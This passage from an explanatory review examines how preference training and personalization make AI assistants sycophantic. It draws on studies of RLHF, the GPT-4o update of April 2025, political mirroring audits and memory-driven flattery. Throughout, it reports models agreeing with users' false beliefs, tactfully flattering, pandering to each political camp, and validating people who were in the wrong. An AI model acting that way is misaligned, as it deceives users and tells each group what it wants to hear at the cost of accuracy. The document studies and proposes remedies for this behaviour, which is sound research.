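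The ratings are identical in the two cases, so a developer who looked only at the 60/40 total could not predict whether the model would give everyone the same answer or give each camp its own. The clues to a user's side don't have to be very accurate for the model to give separate answers. When a clue identifies the right camp 60 percent of the time, people who seem to belong to the smaller camp still get the larger camp's answer about 70 percent of the time, but this falls to about 6 percent when the clue is right 70 percent of the time. A modest improvement in what a model can infer about its users could therefore switch it from one shared answer to separate ones.

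When the model can tell which camp a user belongs to, training also exaggerates the difference between the camps. Suppose B is at 0, A is at 1, and people prefer the answers they agree with. The camps' average views are then 0.1 and 0.9, but the model gives them answers at 0 and 1. The gap grows from 0.8 to 1, a slope of 1.25. No rater asked for anything more extreme than their own opinion, but training turns a 90 percent preference within each camp into a near-certain answer.

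Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty for the loss of variety, because a single setting controls both how varied the answers are and how closely the model keeps to its starting behaviour. But removing the penalty would make the answers even less varied. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) shows that without any penalty, the ideal model would give the highest-reward answer every time.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that a model's lean before preference training can also outweigh what raters prefer, if that lean is extreme. In the 60/40 example, a model that started by giving B 99 percent of the time would still give B about 63 percent of the time after training, even though most raters prefer A. A common default can therefore reflect the training text more than anyone's approval.

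Whether this is harmful depends on why the raters disagree. If A is true and 40 percent of raters are mistaken, 98 percent is a good result. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37 percent of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of ratings released by Anthropic. They say much of this disagreement is probably random noise, which favouring the majority helps to remove. But the formula treats carelessness, factual error and differences in values the same way.

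### When training increases agreement

The two-camp example assumes that approval follows the user's side. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training will make a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. They sort the starting model's answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user, and give each answer a weight of exp(reward / β) (their β is the reciprocal of the one used here). Training increases agreement exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average weight than the correcting ones. With light training, this amounts to comparing average rewards, but with strong training, a few very highly rated answers can outweigh all the rest.

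Raters who dislike obvious flattery can still train a model to flatter tactfully. Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief 20 percent of the time before training. Four-fifths of these agreeing answers are tactful, and raters prefer them to a correction 60 percent of the time. The rest are grovelling, and raters prefer them to a correction only 1 percent of the time. On average, agreement earns less reward than correction, so very light training (a β of 3) reduces agreement slightly, to 19 percent. With stronger training (a β of 0.1), the model learns to drop the grovelling and give the tactful answers, and agreement rises to 92 percent.

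The size of the change also depends on how much the model's answers varied before training. If it almost always corrected the user, training has few agreeing answers to reinforce. This is one reason to expect less sycophancy on well-known facts than on questions where the model might give either answer.

Shapira and colleagues tested the condition on factual questions, adding either a user's wrong guess or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. This increased agreement on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and reduced it on the others. So on most of these questions, correcting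 answers earned more approval, even though the researchers had designed the prompts to invite agreement.

The bias that Shapira and colleagues describe favours the user's side of a debate, whichever side that is. Raters can reward an answer for supporting gun control when the user supports it, and for opposing gun control when the user opposes it. A reward model trained on both sets of ratings learns to reward agreement with the user, even if the data is balanced between the two sides.

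Raters might prefer answers that agree with the user because they share the user's belief, or because agreement seems kinder even when they don't. If shared belief is an important reason, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and haven't tested it, but it matters in practice because a thumbs-up button collects ratings from the person who wrote the prompt.

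### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether raters favor answers that match the user's beliefs. They had GPT-4 label how the answers in 15,000 pairs from the HH-RLHF dataset differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, then calculated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

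Sharma and colleagues also tested the model used to predict preferences in training Claude 2, an early Anthropic assistant. When a user had stated a common misconception, it scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation in 95 percent of cases. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing answer 45 percent of the time. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had selected the best of 4,096 attempts at each.

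Using this model to improve an assistant's answers had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, while picking the highest-scoring of several answers reduced other kinds. The assistant was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings could not have been the only cause.

These results supported a popular explanation for sycophancy, that people like agreement and models learn to provide it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested this explanation by checking whether the agreement was deserved, since an assistant that agrees with a true statement is being accurate, not sycophantic. The study used an AI grader to assess the user's claim and how far each answer supported it in three collections of ratings. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers rated answers as if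 they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public compared answers from different models. In Community Alignment, people in five countries rated answers for research on how values differ.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
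|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

Preferred answers were more agreeable in all three collections, but ties were the most common result, and much of the preference for agreement involved valid claims. This weakens the idea that raters simply want flattery. It is consistent with Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters favored both truthfulness and agreement. But a model trained on many valid claims could still learn the simpler rule that agreement is rewarded, and apply it to false claims.

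The contested moral claims matter at least as much for polarization as the invalid ones. Agreeing with someone on a question that divides reasonable people may not be an error, so a test for inappropriate agreement can miss it. But if raters on both sides reward such agreement, each side will hear its own view. The margins on these claims are among the largest in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

The differences between the collections suggest that developers have some control over this. On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly against it. The difference could come from who the raters were, what they thought their task was or which prompts they saw. Bhattacharjee and colleagues can't separate these causes, and they didn't train any models on the ratings.

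Training can greatly magnify a weak preference. If raters prefer an agreeing answer only 53 percent of the time, a model that agrees half the time before training will agree 77 percent of the time afterward when β is 0.1. But real answers differ in many other ways that raters care about, and Claude 2's mixed results show that this simple calculation can fail.

### When the rater is another model

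AI judges now do much of the rating, following written instructions called rubrics. This removes the human rater's wish for agreement, but the wording of a rubric can still reward agreement. In their second study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" users' views, and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

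For each of 20 such values, the researchers trained one version of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a rubric that emphasized the value and another with a rubric that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the versions trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88 percent of test cases on average, compared with 36.93 percent for their opposites. The gap had grown from 0.34 percentage points after ten steps to 2.95 points, and it was still growing when training ended. For supportiveness alone, the gap was nearly 6 points.

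Part of that difference comes from the opposing rubrics, which made models less agreeable than usual. A model trained with a neutral judge scored 37.89 percent, so emphasizing the values added only about 2 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had also searched for values likely to produce the effect, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that well-meant instructions can teach sycophancy, but not that they usually do. (In the third study, a profile of the user placed just before the question had a larger effect, with no further training.)

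### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest example of training on user approval going wrong in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released over April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

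The GPT-4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down often means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes, including to how the model used memory and recent data, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which led the model to give supportive but disingenuous answers.

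The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Most automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded positively. It later called the decision "the wrong call".

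By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if users liked the model.

OpenAI's account is the company's early explanation, not an experiment, and it doesn't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed because several changes went into the update together. Still, the episode complicates the idea that central control of assistants leads to convergence, because one company's change to one model gave hundreds of millions of people an assistant that was more inclined to endorse whatever each of them was feeling.

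### Warmth without ratings

A model can also become more sycophantic without learning from anyone's approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) collected 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while preserving the facts. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten answers using supervised fine-tuning, which involves no ratings or rewards.

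The warmer models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.43 percentage points on average, on tests of general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The gap was 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question, and 12.1 points when they also expressed an emotion. It was still about 7 points when users revealed neither beliefs nor feelings, so only around 4 of the 11 points can be due to the stated belief, and the rest is a general loss of accuracy.

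To test whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same answers. These models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. Most of the warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem. Asking a model in its system prompt to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

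One possible explanation is that warmth often goes along with avoiding disagreement in human writing, so a model that learns one learns some of the other. If so, a company's assistant could use the same friendly tone with every user and still confirm each user's different beliefs. But the tests used questions with known answers, and commercial developers may use more elaborate training that separates warmth from agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding both warmth and accuracy, and training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists.

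### What developers do about it

The most direct remedy for sycophancy is to make it costly during training. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that the smallest amount that stops training from increasing agreement is

β × log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

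and that this changes the trained model as little as possible. For the model with tactful and grovelling answers, the deduction would be about 0.38, which is slightly less than the reward that a tactful agreeing answer gains over a correction. It would return agreement to the original 20 percent but not remove it. The researchers haven't trained a model this way. It would require a reliable detector of agreement, and models might learn to agree in ways that the detector misses, for instance by choosing which facts to mention.

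OpenAI put a similar idea into practice by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent among paying ones. The same kind of training that encouraged sycophancy can evidently reduce it when the reward changes.

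A year later, in August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for ChatGPT's paying users, partly to make it less likely to agree uncritically when a correction would be more useful, IT Brief New Zealand reported. The accompanying system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), covers factual errors and emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy, so outsiders can't compare the result with the GPT-5 figures. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.5 for sycophancy before release.

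A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs helps little with political and moral opinions, because nobody can label most of them false. Penalizing all agreement on such questions would reduce mirroring but increase homogenization. If the model in the two-camp example stopped responding to the user's side, it would go back to giving everyone answer A 98 percent of the time.

Slocum and colleagues address the second problem. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, has one setting for the variety of answers and another for how closely the model keeps to its starting behaviour. At one extreme, a model that starts at 50/50 would give A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, matching the raters. A more moderate setting, with twice the usual weight on variety, would give A about 88 percent of the time. In tests on a small model, the method produced more varied answers with less loss of quality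 than the usual approach of adding randomness to each word, though quality still fell if the researchers pushed variety too far. The variety is random and doesn't depend on the user's views, so the method preserves minority answers without mirroring the user. But someone who asks only once may see only one answer.

Another approach is to have the assistant explain several views to everyone. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic trains Claude to analyze opposing political viewpoints with equal depth and quality, partly by encouraging character traits that support this. Claude's system prompt also instructs it to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to be able to describe each side in terms its supporters would accept, according to Fortune (2025). On Anthropic's own test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent for even-handedness, close to Google's Gemini 2.5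 Pro (97 percent) and xAI's Grok 4 (96 percent), and above OpenAI's GPT-5 (89 percent) and Meta's Llama 4 (66 percent).

An assistant could be even-handed in this sense and still mirror its users. It could argue for either side equally thoroughly but give each user only the case for the side they already favour.

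## Tests of whether political answers change with the user

Researchers usually estimate an assistant's slope on political questions by using simulated users. Some are fixed scripts, and others are language models told to talk like, say, a conservative who distrusts the news media. The researchers repeat each conversation many times, vary the user's politics, and have people or other language models score the answers. If the users differ only in their politics, a consistent difference between the answers must come from what the users revealed about their politics.

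These tests measure what an assistant tells users with different views, but they can't measure how its answers affect people's beliefs because no people take part. A simulated user's change of opinion is only text generated by a language model.

### Two tests that seem to disagree

In March 2026, two such tests reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and Grok. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek played Americans of five political types, from an anti-establishment left-wing activist to a right-wing populist, each in a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic version. These simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without ever stating their ideology. They were instructed to win the chatbot over, and to end the conversation with one code word if they succeeded or another if they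 judged that it would never agree. *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations, and the effect was strongest for users with extreme views.

Burn-Murdoch, writing in the Financial Times, tested chatbots on 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political views. According to Hvylya, each chatbot discussed each topic several times with simulated users. Half of these users had no political background, and the other half had beliefs based on those of real Americans. Burn-Murdoch then used YouGov polling to match users to the chatbots that people with their politics tend to choose. Grok moved conversations toward the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek moved them toward the centre-left. All four moved hardliners on both sides away from the extremes, even when the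 chatbots had information about the user's leanings.

The technologist James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), called this analysis "at best, questionable". Burn-Murdoch had calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average of the starting opinion (80 percent) and the chatbot's response (20 percent). Rosen-Birch objected that the study cited for the 20 percent figure had tested models built to persuade people, so it is weak evidence of how far ordinary answers move anyone. Rosen-Birch also argued that nobody has shown that simulated users respond as real people do, and that the analysis ignored sycophancy.

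The charge about sycophancy isn't quite fair, because Burn-Murdoch included users whose leanings the chatbots could see. The objection to the 20 percent is sound, but it affects the size of the result more than its direction. If a user starts at x, hears an answer at a, and gives that answer a weight of w, then

new view = (1 − w)x + wa

so the user moves by w(a − x). Halving the weight halves the movement, but at any weight a hardliner moves inward if the answer is closer to the centre than the hardliner's own view. Burn-Murdoch's calculation is therefore reasonable evidence about what the chatbots said. It is much weaker evidence about people, because it assumes that they move toward whatever answer they get. If agreement makes people more certain instead, as it does in the model by Chandra and colleagues, the formula fails whatever the weight.

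### How an answer can favour the user's side and still be moderate

Bisbee and colleagues tested whether the chatbot shifted to the user's side, while Burn-Murdoch tested whether its answer was less extreme than the user's view, and both can be true of the same answer.

In a later audit, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with models from six developers. Most of the scripted users revealed their opinion while chatting about a topic for seven turns, then asked a direct question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a straight answer. Two language models scored each answer on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 6.79 with users who had revealed nothing. With users who had revealed their opinion, its averages ranged from 4.82 for strong conservatives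 to 8.40 at the liberal end.

Timoneda didn't place the users' own views on this scale, so suppose a strong conservative is at 1 and a strong liberal is at 9. Suppose also that each moves a fifth of the way toward the answer, as Burn-Murdoch assumed.

| | Strong conservative | Strong liberal | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own view | 1.00 | 9.00 | 8.00 | 5.00 |
| GPT-5.5's answer | 4.82 | 8.40 | 3.58 | 6.61 |
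| View after moving a fifth of the way | 1.76 | 8.88 | 7.12 | 5.32 |
| The same, if both users had heard the default of 6.79 | 2.16 | 8.56 | 6.40 | 5.36 |

GPT-5.5 clearly mirrors its users. Its answer is about 2 points more conservative than its default for the conservative user and 1.6 points more liberal for the liberal user. Yet both answers are closer to the middle than the users are, so both users become more moderate. The slope is the 3.58-point gap between the answers divided by the 8-point gap between the users' starting views, or about 0.45. It stays below 1 for any two starting views more than 3.58 points apart, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact positions assumed here.

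Mirroring leaves the gap at 7.12, whereas giving everyone the default answer would have reduced it to 6.40. Mirroring therefore cancels about 45 percent of the narrowing that the default answer would have produced. Under this formula, this share always equals the slope.

Moderates can also move away from the centre while the gap between users narrows. If GPT-5.5's answers change evenly between the two ends, its neutral point on abortion is about 7.9. A mild liberal at 7 would get an answer at about 7.5 and become slightly more liberal. A mild conservative at 3 would get an answer at about 5.7 and shift further in the liberal direction than the mild liberal did, so the two would end up closer together. This fits Burn-Murdoch's finding that GPT moves most people slightly to the left but pulls the far left toward the centre.

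### What counted as agreement

In *AI Pandering*, the simulated users themselves decided when the chatbot had agreed, so the figure of 60 to 90 percent is not a rate of mirroring. Some of the views they defended were also easy to accept. The right-wing populist's list included the views that people have a right to question official medical claims and that questioning elections is a legitimate democratic act. A chatbot could agree with both without accepting that vaccines are dangerous or that anyone stole an election. The mainstream liberal's list included the claim that US elections are overwhelmingly secure, which an accurate assistant would tell any user.

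Bisbee and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, asking the chatbots the same factual questions at the end of every conversation. One was whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave a clear no in roughly 60 to 70 percent of its replies to the right-wing populists, compared with over 85 percent for centrists and liberals. The softer replies typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigators had found no evidence. ChatGPT's answers on the main cause of global warming and on whether vaccines do more harm than good hardly varied with the user's politics. But when the researchers asked for numerical ratings, the chatbots reported different levels of confidence in the same facts to different users.

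The chatbots' recommendations varied more than their factual answers. They recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives. ChatGPT made about two-thirds of its recommendations of George Orwell's books to the right-wing populists, and it suggested health-food and vegan restaurants to the left-wing activists about three times as often as to any other group. The differences in restaurant suggestions are harmless, but the differences in news sources could matter, because a user may get a moderate answer and then follow the chatbot's advice to a partisan outlet.

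How much the answers change with the user also depends heavily on the topic. On climate change, four of Timoneda's six models gave strong sceptics and strong believers answers within 0.2 points of each other, close to the scientific consensus at the top of the scale. Google's Gemma declined to take a position with sceptics about half the time. Grok averaged 6.78 with strong sceptics, against 9.64 with users who had revealed nothing, and sometimes told sceptics that the warming was mostly natural. All six models condemned Nazism, even to a sympathizer. But all six mirrored users' opinions about pineapple on pizza, which Timoneda takes as evidence that the models can mirror anyone and that developers' choices restrain them on other subjects.

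On well-established facts, then, most of these models have a slope close to 0 and should bring people's views closer together, at least if people believe the answers. The slope can be much higher on a question of values, as it was for abortion. Burn-Murdoch's 61 topics included both policy preferences and beliefs about society, so an average across them could hide large differences between topics.

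Longer conversations tend to increase mirroring. In Timoneda's abortion conversations, users stated their view in four successive messages before asking the question. The difference between DeepSeek's replies to conservatives and liberals was about three times as large after the fourth message as after the first. By then its replies averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. If the users stand at 1 and 9, that is a slope of about 0.5, meaning the replies were about half as far apart as the users. In *AI Pandering*, the chatbots' replies also grew modestly more similar to the users' messages as the conversations went on. Single-question tests will therefore tend to underestimate mirroring in a long political argument.

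Most real users probably reveal less about their politics than the simulated ones do, so Bisbee and colleagues call their estimates a "ceiling". To check this, they analysed 7,674 real political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older ChatGPT models, leaving out those in which the user had asked for a particular viewpoint. They scored each side's vocabulary from liberal (−1) to conservative (+1), using pairs such as "undocumented worker" and "illegal immigrant". A one-point difference in users' scores went with a difference of only 0.32 points in ChatGPT's, although random error in the scores lowers such estimates, and two people can use the same word while holding different opinions. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) also found a small effect in real accounts, where turning on memory moved answers toward the user's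 party by 0.10 standard deviations.

### When a model declines to take a side

Many assistants respond to contested questions by describing both sides and endorsing neither, which Timoneda counts as a refusal. GPT-5.5 refused in 7 percent of its answers on abortion, while the other five models refused in 76 to 100 percent. If a researcher scores each refusal as a 5, most of the models appear balanced, even though the answers in which they take a position can be very different.

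DeepSeek, for example, averaged 0.09 with strong conservatives and as high as 8.21 with other groups. If the users' own views were at 1 and 9, its slope would be slightly above 1, and the conservative would hear something more extreme than their own view. This estimate is based on only 178 answers, because DeepSeek refused about three-quarters of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strong conservatives but only 3 percent of those to everyone else, and Gemma never took a position.

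These transcripts don't show how a refusal affects the user's opinion. A reader might treat a balanced summary like an answer of 5 and move toward the middle, or might pick out the arguments for their own side. Refusing the final question also doesn't undo what the model said earlier. DeepSeek had already favoured each user's side before anyone asked for its opinion.

Scoring refusals as moderate can also conceal a change between versions. Timoneda compared Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested in July. When Grok 3 took a position with strong liberals, it averaged 9.2. Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how often the user had pressed for an answer. It still favoured conservatives' views when talking to them. Counting every refusal as a 5 gives overall averages of 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3, so the two versions would look similar.

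### When a model mirrors one side more than the other

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that models change their answers far more for conservatives than for progressives. They gave six models multiple-choice questions from national opinion surveys, sometimes adding a sentence in which the user identified as a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat. On the 500 questions that most divide the two parties, they checked whose typical answers the models' answers resembled:

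| What the user revealed | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

By a finer measure, which takes account of how far the answers move, the shift for conservatives was eight times as large as the shift for progressives. The likeliest reason is that the default answers were already close to those of Democrats and had little room to move further left. In line with this, the models with the strongest left-wing defaults moved furthest for conservatives, although six models are too few to establish the pattern firmly. (The lean depends on the country and the task: in a Swedish test reported by Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), every model but Grok came out near the centre.)

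The models' default answers may partly be mirroring. Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. When the user had revealed nothing, the models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75 percent of the time. They usually described this unknown person as a researcher, pollster or academic. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but models may be answering questionnaires with what they predict academics would like.

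*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (November 2026) seems to find the opposite bias. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues ran nearly 150,000 conversations with four downloadable models from the Qwen and Llama families. Simulated users argued for or against a political proposition for five turns, and other language models judged whether the tested model accepted their arguments. The tested models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more often than from right-leaning users.

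Elbouanani and colleagues then separated users' politics from the positions they defended. For instance, a left-wing and a right-wing user might both oppose a tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because it extends the power of the state. By the fifth turn, the models accepted left-wing users' arguments for progressive positions 80 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for radical-right users' arguments for the same positions. For conservative positions, the figures were 37 and 11 percent, respectively. The models therefore responded to the kind of reasoning as well as the conclusion.

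This preference changed when the researchers gave two Qwen models further training on political articles from Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia. The advantage of left-wing over right-wing users disappeared in the larger model and reversed very slightly in the smaller one. Training on matching Wikipedia articles did not remove the advantage.

The study also tested the models on arguments real people had posted on a debate website. By the last turn, the models accepted 39 percent of real left-wing debaters' arguments, compared with 82 percent for simulated left-wing users who chose their own position. Elbouanani and colleagues point out that the simulated users kept pressing the model toward one conclusion, while the real debaters had been writing to another person. The simulated users in *AI Pandering* had similar instructions to persuade, which is another reason to expect less agreement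 in ordinary use.

The findings on conservatives and left-leaning users are partly compatible, because Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far answers moved from the default, while Elbouanani and colleagues measured whether the model ended up agreeing with the user. For example, a model whose default is 7.5 on the abortion scale might answer 3.5 to a conservative at 1 and 8 to a liberal at 9. Its answer moves eight times as far for the conservative, but the liberal still gets an answer closer to their own view. This doesn't explain why the models favoured left-wing users over right-wing users defending the same position, which appears to be a separate bias.

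The gap between the two answers depends on the sum of the model's movements toward the users, not on whether those movements are equal. In this example, the answers are 4.5 points apart and the users are 8 points apart, so the slope is still below 1. A model with a default of 5 that moved 2.25 points toward each user would give answers of 2.75 and 7.25, which are also 4.5 points apart. Unequal movements do change the average answer, which is 5.75 for the unequal model and 5 for the equal one. So the unequal mirroring that Törnberg and Schimmel found would widen the gap compared with giving everyone the default answer, but it could still narrow the gap compared with using no assistant.

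Liberal and conservative users could move further apart if one side trusts the assistant less. Suppose that, on a scale where higher numbers are more liberal, mild liberals at 7 hear an answer at 8 and move a fifth of the way toward it, to 7.2, while mild conservatives at 3 ignore what they hear. The gap grows from 4 to 4.2. An assistant that resists right-wing users' arguments might cause such distrust, but only experiments with people can show whether it does.

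The gap could also widen if the two sides use different assistants. When the assistants took a position on abortion, GPT-5.5 averaged 8.40 with users at the liberal end and Grok 4.3 averaged 0.07 with strong conservatives. That 8.33-point gap is slightly wider than the assumed 8 points between the users. But Grok refused most of the time, so few conservatives would get such an answer. Burn-Murdoch's calculation allowed for partisan differences in which chatbots people use, and hardliners on both sides still moved toward the centre on average.

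## Tests of memory, user profiles and chosen personas

Timoneda's scripted users spent several messages revealing their opinions before they asked a political question. An assistant with a memory can have that information before the conversation begins, along with nonpolitical details such as the user's job, diet and holiday plans. Several studies have tested how such information changes the answers.

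### What the main assistants remember

ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved notes, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can also write custom instructions about what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond. The first version of memory, from April 2024, relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. ChatGPT now also builds a summary of each user from past conversations in the background. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, announced a more capable version for paying users in the US, with other countries and free users to follow within weeks.

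Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says memory is on by default for individual users, whether or not they pay. Syracuse University describes this memory as a running summary of details such as the user's role, preferences and favourite format. Claude's memory excludes health, politics and gender identity unless the user opts in, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*. Google says Gemini also uses past chats by default, and 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that the feature was reaching free users everywhere except Europe. Woodward's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (2026) says Gemini can also read a user's Gmail, photos, and YouTube and search history, but only if the user connects them.

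These features give the model extra text along with the question: the user's instructions, a summary of the user or passages from old chats. The companies disclose little about how they select and word this text. Suppose someone asks about the minimum wage, and the model also receives a note that this person owns a café and likes short answers. The preference for short answers should change only the form of the reply, meaning its length, tone, examples or level of difficulty. Owning a café could justify different advice, because a higher minimum wage would affect the user's costs. But neither detail should change the estimate of how many jobs a higher minimum wage would create or destroy.

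OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes controls for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji, which are meant to change only how an answer is written. Custom instructions and memory can also change what it concludes. OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries useful details forward, follows the user's preferences and stays up to date. All three criteria favor using personal information, and none measures whether answers stay the same when they should.

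### Personal advice

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of memory using real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini as they would normally use an assistant, making an average of 90 requests each. The researchers then gave these conversations to five models, either in full or condensed into a memory profile, and compared the answers with those the same models gave without any context.

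The study distinguishes agreement sycophancy, which is excessive approval of the user, from perspective sycophancy, which is excessive adoption of the user's outlook. To measure agreement sycophancy, Jain and colleagues adapted ten disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged the poster to be at fault in all ten. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

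| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

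This kind of sycophancy can divide people even if the model knows nothing about their politics. Suppose two people have treated each other badly, and each asks Gemini 2.5 Pro whether they were wrong. If the two answers are independent and the rates in the table apply, the chance that neither person is criticized is about 9 percent without memory profiles and about 56 percent with them.

The increase doesn't seem to come from knowing the user well. Models that guessed a student's personality more accurately were no more sycophantic toward that student. Some models also became more agreeable after reading conversations that contained nothing about the user, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. Llama's figures are less reliable because long contexts sometimes made it produce gibberish, and the researchers had to exclude those cases. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction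 to personalize, which accompanied the memory profiles, mattered more than the personal details.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, used profiles without any such instruction and got a different result. They invented 500 people by randomly combining traits such as age, education and personality, and asked nine models questions with and without one of these profiles. Another model compared each pair of answers. If profiles made no difference, it would pick the personalized answer half the time on any given quality.

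On 250 disputes from the same Reddit forum, the personalized answer was more emotionally validating in 64 percent of pairs and more hedged in 68 percent. It was no more likely to excuse the user. The figure for assigning responsibility was 50.3 percent, and no model differed significantly from an even split. The missing instruction may explain why Jain and colleagues found so much more agreement. But the two studies also used different models and scoring methods, and neither tested the instruction separately.

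When users asked for personal advice, profiles made the models more likely to challenge how users saw their own problems. For example, someone who asks how to stop a partner complaining about late nights at work may be assuming that the complaints are the problem. The personalized answer was more accepting of such assumptions in only 27 percent of pairs, but it was more validating in 66 percent. Personalization can evidently make an answer both more sympathetic in tone and more critical, although Kelley and Riedl caution that users may take the sympathy as agreement.

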